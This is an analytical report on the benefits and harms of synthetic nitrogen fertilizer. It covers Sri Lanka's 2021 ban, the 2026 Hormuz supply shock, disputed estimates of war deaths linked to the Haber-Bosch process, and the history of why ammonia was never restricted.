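Until recently nobody had a continuous record of which crops receive the fertilizer. A team led by Deepak Ray spent six years building one from 800,000 data points, using software to fill the gaps, according to the University of Minnesota's *First-of-its-kind fertilizer study reveals where the world can boost food production*. The record covers 156 crops in every country from 1980 to 2022. The regions that use the most nitrogen apply more than ten times as much per hectare as those that use the least. Parts of Europe that overused fertilizer in the early 1980s have been cutting back, and so have parts of China that overused it in the early 2000s. Ethiopia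 and Vietnam started very low and are applying more. Much of sub-Saharan Africa still uses very little fertilizer and could increase its harvests by using more.

The record covers only what farmers apply, so it can't be used alone to estimate how much extra grain each field would produce. An African field that lacks water or phosphorus may respond less than the hypothetical maize field does. But the ranking of regions is probably right, because added nitrogen raises yields most in fields that have very little of it.

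### Where there is nitrogen to spare

Much of the nitrogen that farmers buy never reaches a crop. In the 1990s, crops took up only about half of the nitrogen that reached fields, and Asian rice took up as little as 30% of the nitrogen in its fertilizer. Where farmers scattered urea onto flooded paddies, as much as 60% or 70% of the nitrogen could escape. Escaped nitrogen pollutes air and water, and a farmer who loses less of it can buy less fertilizer. American corn growers harvested 42 kilograms of grain per kilogram of fertilizer nitrogen in 1980 and 57 by 2000. At the later rate, the same crop needs about a quarter less nitrogen. That improvement took twenty years, though, and a farmer who suddenly lost access to urea could not make it within a month.

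Rich countries also use nitrogen to grow more protein than their people need. In 2002 Smil estimated how much of it they could give up. They used about 35% of the world's nitrogen fertilizer, and Smil judged that they could cut their use by half, or even by two-thirds, and still feed themselves adequately:

- Cutting by half: 35% × 1/2 = 17.5% of world use
- Cutting by two-thirds: 35% × 2/3 = 23.3% of world use

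The world then used about 85 million tons of fertilizer nitrogen a year, so some 15 to 20 million tons could have been cut without causing malnutrition in those countries. A proportional estimate, however, implies that if fertilizer kept 40% of six billion people alive, cutting 17.5% to 23.3% of it would have killed 420 to 560 million of them.

Smil's estimate is a judgement about diets, not the output of a model. People in rich countries each had almost 100 grams of protein available a day, more than half of it from animals, and a lot of the fertilizer grew animal feed. With less fertilizer, they would have eaten less meat and more grain.

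A restriction that harms nobody in the country that adopts it can still cause hunger elsewhere if it reduces food exports. In the late 1990s, about a third of the nitrogen in the American harvest left the country as food and feed. Smil expected that a deep cut in American fertilizer use would weaken these exports but leave the country's own food supply safe. If Americans responded by eating less meat, the grain that would have fed their animals could still be exported. But if they kept eating as before and outbid foreign buyers, countries that import grain would face the shortage.

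Low-income countries had much less room to cut. People there averaged under 70 grams of protein a day, which would have been adequate only if it had been shared equally. Smil concluded that for at least a third of humanity, nitrogen fertilizer made the difference between malnutrition and an adequate diet. The same percentage cut that reduces meat consumption in Ohio could leave families in Bihar without enough protein.

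These figures are more than twenty years old, and some of the excess nitrogen use is now in different places. China, where a ton of synthetic nitrogen feeds half as many people as in the United States, probably has more room to cut its use today than much of Europe, where farmers have already made some cuts.

### How far substitutes could go

Farmers can replace some synthetic nitrogen by planting more legumes and by returning more manure, sewage and food waste to the land. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui (2023), in *Sevenfold variation in global feeding capacity*, built a model to find the most people that the world's existing farmland could feed with and without industrial fertilizer. The central calculation is simple:

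people fed = (food per hectare × hectares of farmland × share that reaches consumers) ÷ food per person

The estimate measures food by the nitrogen in its protein. In 2013 the world produced 44 million tons of edible nitrogen. About 78% became food, and the rest went to seed, losses and other uses. The food supplied 7.2 billion people with about 4.8 kilograms of nitrogen each.

In the model, food per hectare depends on six inputs. It rises with crop yields, grass yields, the efficiency with which livestock turn feed into food, and the share of crop residues that animals eat. It falls when farmers feed more crops to animals or keep more of their land under grass. Chatzimpiros and Harchaoui checked the model against records from 1961 to 2013 and then set its inputs to the highest levels they found plausible.

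In the industrial scenarios, farmers have all the fertilizer they want, and every region gets the best yields its natural conditions allow. In the organic scenarios, nitrogen limits the harvest. Depending on the scenario, legumes and other organisms fix between 70 million (the current amount) and 100 million tons of nitrogen a year. Between 5% (the current share) and 30% of the nitrogen in food returns to farmland as waste. Crops take up between 44% (the current share) and 70% of the nitrogen on cropland.

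The model gives about 8 to 20 billion people with industrial fertilizer and about 3 to 14 billion with organic methods. Diet explains much of the spread, as these results for industrial farming and for organic farming at the highest efficiency show:

| Diet | Industrial | Organic, highest efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The diet that feeds the most people | About 20 billion | 13.9 billion |
| 26% of protein from animals | 13.6 billion | 12.2 billion |
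| No animal protein | 17.4 billion | 6.6 billion |

Meat usually wastes crops, but the last row reflects a benefit of keeping animals in an organic farm system. Animals on pasture eat grass that people cannot, and their manure carries nitrogen to cropland. An organic system without animals loses that supply.

The industrial and organic ranges overlap because their ends assume different diets and practices. The low industrial figure assumes that up to 70% of crops go to animals, while the high organic figure assumes that none do and that farmers waste far less nitrogen than they do now. Fertilizer still makes a considerable difference despite this overlap. With current diets, current efficiency and no extra legumes or recycling, organic farming could feed about 5 billion people, over 3 billion fewer than are alive today. Raising efficiency to the top of its range, with nothing else changed,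 would bring that to 7.5 billion.

All of these numbers, including the low ones, are upper limits. The model assumes that trade moves food to wherever people need it, and that fields keep growing mostly cereals, which yield more than fruit and vegetables. The highest figures also assume efficiencies that the world is not close to reaching, and the share of nitrogen that crops take up has fallen since 1961. The organic scenarios are hard to check against real farms because only about 1.5% of farmland is certified organic, and many organic farms get industrial nitrogen indirectly, in manure from animals that ate fertilized crops.

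The model also doesn't include a timetable. A government replacing synthetic nitrogen would have to give farmers years to rotate in legumes and bring livestock and crops closer together, but Sri Lanka's government gave its farmers a few weeks.

### Sri Lanka's ban of 2021

Gotabaya Rajapaksa won Sri Lanka's presidency in 2019 after promising to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In late April 2021 the cabinet instead approved an immediate ban on imports of synthetic fertilizers and pesticides, and the rules took effect on 6 May. Sri Lanka made no urea of its own, so farmers could not keep using it as stocks ran out.

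The government gave two main reasons. Ministers blamed farm chemicals for kidney disease in rice-growing districts, and they wanted to save foreign currency. Fertilizer imports had cost roughly $260 million in 2020, and world prices were rising.

Official figures for the 2021 rice harvest look normal, at about 5.1 million tons of unmilled rice, because farmers had brought in the main crop before the ban and many still had fertilizer for the smaller crop that followed. The next main crop, sown from about October 2021, came to about 1.9 million tons, down 37% from 3.1 million a year earlier. For 2022 as a whole, rice output fell by about a third, to 3.4 million tons, and tea output fell by about 16%, from 300 million kilograms to 250 million. Sri Lanka normally grows nearly all of its own rice, but it had to import large amounts, and it had less tea to export to earn the dollars to pay for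 them.

Organic substitutes did not arrive in time. The government ordered organic fertilizer from a Chinese company, then refused the shipment after Sri Lankan laboratories reported harmful bacteria in it. After months of farmers' protests, the government eased the rules in October and lifted the fertilizer ban on 24 November 2021. By then much of the main rice crop had been planted, and world urea prices had more than doubled since the spring.

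People disagree about how much of the damage to blame on the ban, because Sri Lanka had a currency crisis at the same time. Tax cuts in 2019 had weakened the government's finances, the pandemic had stopped tourism, and large foreign debts were falling due. In April 2022 the country suspended payments on its foreign debt, and in July Rajapaksa fled and resigned. The shortage of dollars began before the ban and was one of the reasons for it, but some critics of organic farming attribute the whole collapse to the ban. Others argue that Sri Lanka could not have afforded its usual fertilizer even without the ban.

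Comparing the two rice seasons helps separate the effect of the ban from that of the currency crisis. Farmers sowed the main crop during the ban or just after it ended. When the ban began, the central bank still held over $4 billion in reserves, enough to pay for fertilizer even at higher prices, so the ban probably explains most of that crop's 37% loss. Farmers sowed the second crop in the spring of 2022, months after the ban ended, and it was still roughly 30% smaller than the year before. By then the country had run out of money for fertilizer and fuel, so the currency crisis better explains that loss.

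In either season, the sudden loss of most of the fertilizer cut the rice harvest by about a third. The loss did not cause a famine on the same scale because Sri Lanka received imports, Indian credit and food aid. That help was possible because the rest of the world still had fertilizer and grain to sell, and under a worldwide ban no country could provide it.

### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026

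The war in Iran caused a smaller cut in fertilizer supply, but one that affected the whole world. The war began on 28 February 2026 and soon closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. According to Arita, Wang and Glauber's *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks*, the closure blocked about 21 million tons of annual urea export capacity. World urea prices roughly doubled by April.

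Urea is about 46% nitrogen, so 21 million tons contain about 9.7 million tons of nitrogen, or 9% of the 107 million tons of synthetic nitrogen that farmers used in 2019. The loss of exports was probably smaller than the loss of capacity. Food Security Portal's *Iran War* puts the exports suspended by June at 3.9 million tons, or 30% of the Gulf states' annual fertilizer exports. Those annual exports therefore total about 13 million tons, which would contain 6% of the synthetic nitrogen used in 2019 if they were all urea. If the loss of food were proportional to these shares, about 210 to 340 million of the 3.8 billion people whom synthetic nitrogen feeds would lose their food over a full year.

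Fertilizer makers elsewhere could raise output only a little at first. Arita and colleagues note that plants already run at 85% to 95% of capacity when prices are high, and that a new ammonia plant takes three to five years to build. The quickest relief could come from governments that were holding back exports. China cut its urea exports from 5 or 6 million tons in 2021 to 0.26 million in 2024 to keep prices low for its own farmers. It let exports recover in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it had banned them, and it lifted the ban at the end of May.

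Arita and colleagues modelled how export restrictions affect urea prices. If China, Indonesia and Egypt relaxed their restrictions, about 6.1 million tons of urea would return to the market, and prices would fall below their pre-crisis level by early 2027. If exporters instead withdrew another 3.5 million tons, the price would rise by $134 a ton. In the model, export limits moved prices far more than subsidies did, because they removed fertilizer from a market with almost no spare capacity.

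Prices came down sooner than that. By 18 September nitrogen markets were returning to pre-war levels, according to the International Food Policy Research Institute's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure* (2026). The strait was still closed, and phosphate fertilizer remained expensive because its makers were short of sulfur.

Prices probably fell both because new supplies arrived and because buyers gave up. Food Security Portal attributes the first drop, in May, to China's announcement and to weaker demand after the northern spring. The physical shortage continued. At the end of October, *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies* (Rahman, 2026) reported analysts' warnings of smaller harvests and rising food prices. In November, the FAO forecast that world production of nitrogen fertilizer would fall in 2026.

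So far the harvest has held up fairly well. On 4 December the FAO put the world's 2026 cereal crop at 3 billion tons, 1.7% less than the year before. Its index of world food prices was 5.4% higher in November than a year earlier. The fertilizer shortage explains only part of these changes, since a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that disrupts weather around the world, also hurt crops. Many northern farmers had secured their spring fertilizer before the shortage reached them, and more of the effect may come in 2027. The FAO expects high costs to discourage wheat planting in several major producing countries, and says South African farmers may plant about 10% less maize because of costs and weather.

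The newest hunger counts cannot settle the matter, because they describe 2025. The UN World Food Programme's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026) puts the number of undernourished people that year at 645 million. Global Issues' *WFP plans to assist 91 million in 2027 as hunger crisis deepens* (2026) reports that at least 266 million people face acute hunger, meaning a shortage severe enough to threaten lives or livelihoods. allAfrica's *World Food Programme Sets Out 2027 Plan to Assist 91 Million People* (2026) dates this figure to 2025 as well.

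For the effect of the war there are only forecasts:

| Forecast | Additional people | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Acute hunger in 2026, if the conflict lasted through June | 45 million | Energy prices feeding into local prices |
| Undernourished in 2030 | 8 to 19 million | Food inflation from energy and fertilizer costs |

The 45 million figure comes from WFP's *Projected increase in acute food insecurity due to the Middle East conflict*, and Fortune (2026) reports the 2030 range from the UN's annual hunger report. Neither forecast isolates the effect of nitrogen, and both include the effect of higher fuel prices. They therefore probably overstate the effect of the lost fertilizer alone, though a bad harvest in 2027 could still make them too low. Even so, both are several times smaller than the proportional estimate of 210 to 340 million.

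The losses also fell unevenly. India fixes the price its farmers pay for urea, so they keep buying when the world price doubles. Arita and colleagues find that importers without such subsidies, including Brazil and countries in Southeast Asia, have to make most of the cuts. East African farmers get a third of their fertilizer from the Gulf, and the strait closed just as planting began in much of sub-Saharan Africa. In June the WFP estimated that the crisis had left another 2.5 million people in Somalia at risk of being unable to afford basic food. Markets in many of the worst-hit countries had food that poor families could not afford.

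### Sizing a particular cut

To estimate what a restriction on nitrogen would take away, an assessor can work through four steps:

1. Estimate how much nitrogen would really disappear, after other suppliers, legumes and manure have filled part of the gap.
2. Find out whose fields would go short, and how much grain each lost kilogram would cost there.
3. Work out whether the missing harvest would have been animal feed or people's staple food, and who could outbid whom for the rest.
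4. Check how long farmers would have to adjust.

The amount of grain lost to a restriction depends on which fields lose nitrogen, even when the total number of people nitrogen feeds is the same. Suppose a restriction removes 10 million tons of nitrogen and other sources replace 4 million. If the 6 million ton shortfall falls on heavily fertilized fields, like the one at 200 kilograms per hectare, each missing kilogram reduces the harvest by 4 kilograms, and the world loses 24 million tons of grain, or 0.8% of its cereals. If it falls on fields that had only 50 kilograms per hectare, each missing kilogram reduces the harvest by 40 kilograms, and the loss is 240 million tons, or 8%.

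A sudden, near-total cut in fertilizer use is disastrous, as it was in Sri Lanka, and a worldwide one would be far worse. Gradual cuts aimed at overuse can reduce food production very little, which is why parts of Europe and China have been able to make them. Between those extremes, the danger depends mostly on who can pay. India can spend about $32 billion a year on fertilizer subsidies to shield its farmers from a price shock. Most governments in sub-Saharan Africa cannot afford this, so a restriction that raises the world price needs to include money or reserved supplies for them, and the assessor should count that aid as part of the restriction's cost.

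## Counting the harms on the same terms

Harm, like benefit, should count only if it would not have happened anyway. The best-known figure for deaths from synthetic ammonia ignores that rule.

### Where the war-death figure comes from

In *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, Erisman and colleagues write that the use of Haber-Bosch nitrogen "can be directly linked to 100–150 million deaths" in twentieth-century wars, though they open the paper with the more cautious "millions". Their footnote cites the First World War entry on *Historical Atlas of the Twentieth Century*, a website where Matthew White collected published death tolls.

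White's own total for war deaths is much lower, at 61 million. White (2007), in *Casualties of war*, counted 42 million soldiers and 19 million civilians, and listed separately 83 million victims of genocide and tyranny and 44 million victims of man-made famine. Polynational War Memorial's *Wars Since 1900*, a database of 268 wars, has a best estimate of 76 million battle-related deaths, including civilians. Milton Leitenberg's *Deaths in Wars and Conflicts Between 1945 and 2000* puts the century's toll at about 231 million, but that covers everyone governments and armies killed or allowed to die, including in famines.

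| What the total includes | Deaths |
|---|---|
| War deaths (White) | 61 million |
| Battle-related deaths since 1900 (Polynational War Memorial) | 76 million (range 72–116 million) |
| War deaths and man-made famine (White) | 105 million |
| War deaths, genocide and tyranny (White) | 144 million |
| All deaths "by human decision" (*Deaths in Wars and Conflicts Between 1945 and 2000*) | 231 million |

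Erisman and colleagues do not explain how they derived 100–150 million deaths from White's site. They may have added famine or genocide to the war deaths, since either sum falls within their range. Or they may have used another total listed there, such as Leitenberg's estimate of 130 to 142 million deaths in wars and conflicts. Any famine deaths in the figure don't belong there, because ammonia has little to do with a famine that a government causes by seizing grain.

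White is also an unusual source for a scientific paper. According to HNN, a history news site, he calls himself an "atrocitologist" and has no formal training in history or statistics. A blog post, *The Triumph and the Tragedy of Atrocitology*, criticizes him for taking medians of second-hand numbers without asking where they came from. His estimate of 17 million deaths in the wars of the medieval conqueror Timur is based on seven newspaper articles and a clergyman's book about the Lost Tribes of Israel. But the criticism mostly concerns events before the nineteenth century, and White's estimates of twentieth-century war deaths are not far from the Polynational War Memorial's.

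A death should count against the Haber-Bosch process only if the person would have lived without the process. Better counting would not fix the main problem with White's total, which is that it includes everyone who died in the wars, whatever killed them and wherever the explosives came from. The century he covers starts thirteen years before the Oppau plant opened, and his total includes German soldiers killed by British shells made with Chilean nitrogen.

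The Globalist (2011) claims that the First World War's 20 million deaths, the Russian Revolution, Hitler's rise and the Holocaust would never have happened without Haber. The timing counts against this, because hundreds of thousands of soldiers had died by the end of 1914, months before BASF made any concentrated nitric acid from its ammonia.

### Germany with and without the Haber-Bosch process

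Germany used 222,500 tons of nitrogen in 1913, according to figures Travis takes from a 1919 German newspaper. More than half came from Chile and less than 2% from Oppau, which opened in September 1913. By late 1918 the sources had changed almost completely. The second column below is approximate because it converts each product's output into nitrogen at a yearly rate.

| Source of Germany's nitrogen | 1913 | Late 1918, yearly rate |
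|---|---|---|
| Chilean nitrate | 116,000 tons | 0 |
| By-product ammonia from coal | 92,000 tons | 50,000 tons |
| Calcium cyanamide | 6,000 tons | 120,000 tons |
| Norwegian nitrate (electric arc) | 4,500 tons | Little or none |
| Haber-Bosch process | 4,000 tons | 195,000 tons |
| Total | 222,500 tons | About 365,000 tons |

Synthetic ammonia was far from ready to replace Chilean nitrate when the British navy cut off Germany's supply, though the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum describes it as "a ready substitute." Oppau was making only 80 tons of ammonia a day by January 1916 and did not reach 250 until the start of 1917. BASF's company history page *1914* describes an ammunition shortage by the end of that year. The army got through the first winter partly on stocks, including more than 20,000 tons of Chilean nitrate that the Belgians had abandoned at Antwerp. The Hoechst dyeworks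 was already making 150 tons of concentrated nitric acid a day, more and more of it from cyanamide.

The Allies could keep buying from Chile. 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate* (2014) reports that Germany took 33% of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913 and none from 1915 onwards, while the American share rose from 17% to 57% by 1918. The share of the nitrate used for explosives rose from about a fifth before the war to almost four-fifths during it. British production of powder and explosives grew from 50,000 tons in 1914 to over 1.86 million tons in 1917.

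The historian Gerd Hardach, whom 1914-1918-online cites, thought that without any synthetic nitrogen, including cyanamide, a shortage of munitions would have cost Germany the war by 1915. The chemist Harold Hartley, who reported on German factories for a British mission in 1919, considered the loss of only the Haber-Bosch process and thought that Germany probably could not have continued after 1916. Jones came to much the same view as Hartley.

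Judging by the tonnages, even 1916 may be too early. In November 1914 German explosives makers needed about 20,000 tons of sodium nitrate a month, or about 37,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Coke ovens and gas works had supplied 92,000 tons of nitrogen in 1913. By 1918 BASF and Hoechst made 515 tons of nitric acid a day, which contained about 42,000 tons of nitrogen a year. Doubling that to allow for smaller producers and for the ammonia in ammonium nitrate gives 84,000 tons, about half of the 170,000 tons a year that Germany was by then getting from cyanamide and coal.

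Without Haber-Bosch, Germany would in theory still have had enough nitrogen for shells, but farmers would have had to give up most of theirs. Only about 86,000 tons would have been left for everything else, in a country that had used 222,500 tons before the war, mostly on its fields. Germans were already going hungry in the winter of 1916. Hartley's judgement included the loss of fertilizer as well as acid, and hunger may have been the better reason to expect an early defeat. In that case, the additional deaths from starvation would offset some of the soldiers' lives saved by the earlier defeat.

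Germany would also have tried to build more cyanamide works. At the power consumption of the time, making another 195,000 tons of nitrogen that way would have needed about 310,000 kilowatts more than the Haber-Bosch process did. That is three times the output of the first power station at Rjukan in Norway, the largest in the world when it opened in 1911. A coal shortage had already shut one German arc plant by early 1917, so Germany could probably have replaced only part of the missing nitrogen.

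O'Connor (2014), in *Arsenal Of Chemistry*, attributes nearly half of Germany's wartime munitions to the process. That figure is close to the process's share of German nitrogen in late 1918, but it looks high for the war as a whole. Even if it is right, Germany would not necessarily have had half as many shells without the process, because the army would have had first call on the remaining nitrogen.

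The harm counted depends heavily on the date of defeat, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the war killed 20 million people, The Globalist's figure, at a steady rate over 51 months.

| When Germany stops fighting | Months of war avoided | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 1915 | 38 | About 15 million |
| End of 1916 | 22 | About 9 million |
| November 1918, as it did | 0 | 0 |

The death rate was not steady, and a peace in 1915 would have changed later events in ways nobody can work out. Still, the highest of these figures is at most 15% of the 100–150 million. The rest would have to come from later wars, above all the Second World War, when the major powers on both sides made synthetic ammonia. Without it, Germany and Japan would again have depended on nitrate shipments that an enemy navy could block, so that war might have been smaller too. But countries could also fight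 over scarce nitrate. Chile took its richest nitrate deposits from Peru and Bolivia in a war from 1879 to 1883.

### The nitrogen that nobody eats

The other harms of synthetic ammonia come from fertilizer. Farmers used about 100 million tons of Haber-Bosch nitrogen in 2005, but people consumed only 17 million tons in crops, meat and dairy products, according to Erisman and colleagues. Most of the other 83 million tons escaped into the environment, though some went into useful products such as wool and hides. About 40% of the fertilizer nitrogen that escapes turns back into harmless nitrogen gas. If nearly all of the 83 million tons escaped, about 50 million tons a year remained reactive.

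A nitrogen atom in a reactive form can do damage several times over. It may leave a field as ammonia, become part of the fine particles that people breathe, fall on a forest, wash into a river and end up feeding algae at the coast. Erisman and colleagues describe changes at each stage:

- Emissions of ammonia and nitric oxide to the air have grown about fivefold since pre-industrial times. They add to particle pollution and to ozone near the ground.
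- Without human activity, about half a kilogram of nitrogen per hectare falls from the air each year. Over large regions more than 10 kilograms now fall. Plants that thrive on nitrogen crowd out those that don't, and the land loses species.
- The flow of reactive nitrogen from land to coastal waters has doubled, causing algal blooms and poorer water.
- Some nitrogen leaves the soil as nitrous oxide, which damages the ozone layer and, ton for ton, warms the climate about 270 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century.

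Nitrogen falling on forests may offset some of the harm, because it can make trees grow faster and store more carbon. Estimates of the extra carbon stored range from 40 to 400 kilograms per kilogram of nitrogen, though Erisman and colleagues consider the highest values unlikely.

These harms are difficult to price. The European Nitrogen Assessment of 2011 estimated the damage from reactive nitrogen in the European Union at 70 to 320 billion euros a year. In 2019 the UN Environment Programme estimated the worldwide damage at 340 billion to 3.4 trillion dollars a year. That range is wide mostly because people disagree about how much a year of healthy life or an intact meadow is worth. Both estimates also include damage from nitrogen oxides emitted by engines and power stations, which is unrelated to ammonia.

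As with the war deaths, the total is larger than what synthetic nitrogen adds, because manure and legumes leak nitrogen too. Farming without synthetic nitrogen would also need far more land to feed the same number of people. If a hectare would have fed 2.28 people in 2008 instead of 4.3, as the earlier reconstruction implies, farmers would have needed almost 1.4 billion more hectares, nearly one and a half times the area of China. Clearing that much forest and grassland would have done more damage to wildlife habitat than the nitrogen now falling on it does.

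An assessor can reasonably assume that there would have been fewer people to feed without synthetic nitrogen, but has to apply that assumption to the benefits as well as the harms. In *From fertiliser to Zyklon B* (2013), the environmental scientist Mark Sutton, one of Erisman's co-authors, credits the process with billions of lives and also blames it for the environmental damage done by the larger population. An assessor who thinks the same people would have lived anyway has to leave out both those lives and that damage.

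A good deal of the pollution is also avoidable. TABLE reports that better farm practice and recycling, along with moving production to more suitable places, could cut nitrogen emissions from the food system by about 30% compared with current trends, without any change in diet. International targets call for a cut of about half, which would probably require people in rich countries to eat less meat. Pollution that farmers could prevent without losing any harvest comes from careless use and isn't necessary for feeding the world.

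Fertilizer pollution counts in favour of a security restriction only if the restriction reduces it. If farmers have to show identification to buy ammonium nitrate but spread as much as before, the rule does nothing to reduce river pollution or algal blooms. If the rule persuades them to stop using more than their crops can absorb, the lower pollution is a real gain. The rule could also make the air slightly worse if farmers switch from ammonium nitrate to urea, which usually loses more ammonia to the air.

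### One counterfactual for both columns

People who weigh ammonia's benefit against its harm often measure the two by different methods. Suppose a town's only factory makes fertilizer that feeds 1,000 people and explosives that kill 50. If it closed, another factory would replace nine-tenths of each product. Closing it would leave 100 people without food and save five lives.

| How the town counts | People fed | People killed | Ratio |
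|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the factory supplies | 1,000 | 50 | 20 to 1 |
| Only what would change if it closed | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |
| All the food, only the extra deaths | 1,000 | 5 | 200 to 1 |
| Only the extra food, all the deaths | 100 | 50 | 2 to 1 |

An admirer of the factory can get a ratio of 200 to 1 and a critic 2 to 1 from the same facts. The top two rows agree only because the other factory replaces the same share of each product, which would rarely happen. When the two rows differ, the second is the right one for deciding whether to close the factory.

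Defenders of ammonia use a double standard when they credit it with feeding everyone who eats fertilized food but ask for proof that a particular war would have ended sooner without it. Erisman and colleagues apply the stricter test to the benefits instead. They subtract the people whom farmers could have fed without nitrogen fertilizer from the number it supports, but they don't subtract the people who would have died anyway from the war deaths.

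Consistency is easier if the assessor first states what disappears and then fills in both columns for that case alone.

| What disappears | Benefit lost | Harm avoided |
|---|---|---|
| The Haber-Bosch process, until 1919 | Part of Germany's wartime harvests | From none to perhaps 15 million war deaths |
| All synthetic nitrogen, for the whole century | Food for up to about half of today's population | Some of the 61 million war deaths, and most fertilizer pollution, minus the damage from clearing more land |
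| All synthetic nitrogen, from tomorrow | Much of the same food, with no time to adjust | Most future fertilizer pollution, but few war deaths at first, because armies hold stocks |
| Anonymous sales of ammonium nitrate | Little or no food | Some bombings, but hardly any war deaths or pollution |

The top row may be surprising because nearly all of the food benefit came decades after an army could first use the process. Farmers used very little synthetic nitrogen before the First World War, and they now use about ten times as much as in 1960. If the process had arrived six years later, the world might have lost little food and been spared part of the war. Nobody could have known that in 1909, and it is no reason to restrict ammonia today, when the food supply depends on it. But it shows that the balance of benefits and harms can change greatly over a technology's life.

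Erisman and colleagues question whether the process has been beneficial on balance right after giving their food and war figures, before they discuss pollution. The war figure gives little support for this doubt, since even all 61 million of White's war deaths would be few beside the four billion births that Erisman and colleagues credit to fertilizer. Pollution supports it better because it is still growing. In every scenario they consider for the next hundred years, the world makes more reactive nitrogen, and the worst scenario ends in a "nitrogen-saturated planet". Still, the harms would outweigh the benefit only if one gave the damage very great weight, or held that the births of people who would otherwise never have existed are no benefit.

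### Harm that a civilization can and cannot recover from

So far this report has counted every death the same, however it comes about. Suppose one technology is certain to kill 10 million people over the next century, and another has a 1 in 800 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths, which is the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, is 10 million in both cases. But more than 99% of people would survive the first disaster and could mourn, rebuild and change the rules, while the second, if it happened, would leave nobody to do so.

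The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar comparison in *Reasons and Persons* in 1984. He imagined peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and human history might continue for a very long time. He thought most people would hold the opposite view.

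A little arithmetic shows why a yearly account can miss this. Let a civilization enjoy a benefit b each year and run a risk p each year of coming to a permanent end. On average it lasts 1/p years, so:

expected total benefit = b ÷ p

With b at 1 and p at 0.1%, the civilization's expected total benefit is 1,000. A technology that raises the yearly benefit by 10% and the yearly risk to 0.2% reduces that total to 1.1 ÷ 0.002, or 550, a loss of almost half. In any single year the technology still looks well worth having, because the gain of 0.1 is about ninety times the amount of that year's benefit expected to be lost to the added risk.

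As arithmetic, this only corrects the expected total, but that total depends on an estimate of p. Governments learn how dangerous fertilizer is from accidents and bombings, and they adjust. Sri Lanka's government tried a ban and lifted it within seven months after seeing its effects. Nobody can learn the rate of a disaster that can happen only once, so the estimate will be poor where it matters most, and there will be no chance to correct it after the disaster if it proves too low. That is a reason to want a wider margin of safety than the expected total alone would suggest.

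The same reasoning is open to abuse. Anyone can assert that a technology has a one-in-a-million chance of ending civilization, and if the future is large enough, the claimed risk will outweigh any benefit. An assessor should ask for a plausible account of how the disaster would happen before assigning it a probability. The same test applies to restrictions. Most can be lifted if they go wrong, but a sudden worldwide ban on synthetic nitrogen would cause enough hunger that governments everywhere might fall, and recovery would be uncertain.

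Nearly all of ammonia's own harms are recoverable. The world's population has more than quadrupled since 1914, despite two world wars. Rivers and coastal waters can improve over years or decades once less nitrogen reaches them, although nitrous oxide stays in the air for about a century and extinct species do not come back. Ammonia's closest link to something worse is through nuclear weapons, many of which use conventional high explosives to compress their core. These weapons need so little explosive that Chilean nitrate or coke-oven ammonia could supply the nitrogen, so people could still have built them without the Haber-Bosch process.

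## Finding out whether the food benefit is what kept ammonia unrestricted

People who make the benefit argument often claim that governments saw Germany use ammonia to arm itself and still left it unrestricted, because restricting something that fed so many people was unthinkable. If this is true, defenders of other dual-use technologies can cite ammonia as a precedent.

The food benefit can explain why ammonia stayed unrestricted only if synthetic nitrogen was feeding a lot of people when governments had the chance to restrict it and the people deciding acted with that food in mind.

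### How much food was at stake, and when

Erisman and colleagues estimated that nitrogen fertilizer fed 44% of the world's six billion people in 2000, or about 2.6 billion. Farmers used about 85 million tons of synthetic nitrogen that year, which works out to about 31 people fed per ton. The table applies that rate to earlier years to give a rough timeline of how many people fertilizer fed.

| Year | Synthetic nitrogen a year | People it could feed | Share of world population | Occasion for restricting it |
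|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 6,000 tons | 190,000 | 0.01% | None proposed, though one company owned the only plant |
| 1919 | 200,000 tons | 6 million | 0.3% | Peace talks, with both main plants in defeated Germany |
| 1939 | 2 million tons | 60 million | 3% | None, with war starting and plants in most industrial countries |
| 1950 | 4 million tons | 120 million | 5% | Allied limits on West German plants, still in force |
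| 2000 | 85 million tons | 2.6 billion | 44% | None, with plants in dozens of countries |

The tonnages for 1939 and 1950 are round estimates. The one for 1919 is the rate that Oppau and Leuna had reached by the end of the war, when much of their ammonia was going into munitions. The one for 1913 is what BASF built Oppau to produce in a full year. By the end of that December the plant had delivered only 1,600 tons, enough for about 50,000 people. That figure comes from a 1922 lecture by Georges Patart, a French explosives engineer, which Gannon (2021), in *La refondation de l'industrie chimique française de l'azote*, reprints in part. (Gannon is Patart's great-grandson and worked partly from family papers, so his account sees events largely from Patart's side.)

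A fixed rate of 31 people per ton probably makes the early figures too low. Fields received less nitrogen then, so each ton added more grain, and people ate less meat. If each ton fed three times as many people in 1950 as in 2000, synthetic nitrogen would have fed about 370 million people in 1950, or 15% of the world. Even then, 86% of the benefit in 2000 would have come after 1950, compared with 95% at the fixed rate.

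So the food benefit was smallest when ammonia synthesis would have been easiest to restrict. In 1919 a few men at Versailles could have stopped nearly all of the world's synthesis, at least for a while. By the time billions of people depended on it, nobody could have done that.

### What people expected

An expected benefit can influence a decision before the benefit arrives, and some people did expect synthetic nitrogen to feed the world. In his 1898 presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Bristol, Crookes warned that the wheat-eating countries were running out of new land and would go short of bread within about thirty years unless chemists learned to take nitrogen from the air.

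Crookes also estimated that to raise wheat yields enough, farmers would have to spread about 12 million tons of Chilean nitrate a year, which contains roughly 1.9 million tons of nitrogen. World output of synthetic nitrogen reached that level around 1939, and by 2000 farmers were using about 45 times as much. Although Crookes gave the most famous warning, he did not foresee a benefit close to the present one.

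The speech was widely publicized, and Travis describes how others took it up. In 1905 the chemist Otto Witt said in Berlin that nitrate would begin to run out by the mid-1920s. Heinrich von Brunck, the managing director of BASF, was in the audience. People worried about supply as well as hunger. Distillations, a history of science magazine, says that Chile's monopoly helped prompt the research, and that Germany took an interest because it feared British control of nitrates.

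The need for food therefore helps explain why chemists and companies looked for the process. But Crookes was giving a reason to invent it. Nobody had yet suggested restricting it, so he had no need to argue against restrictions.

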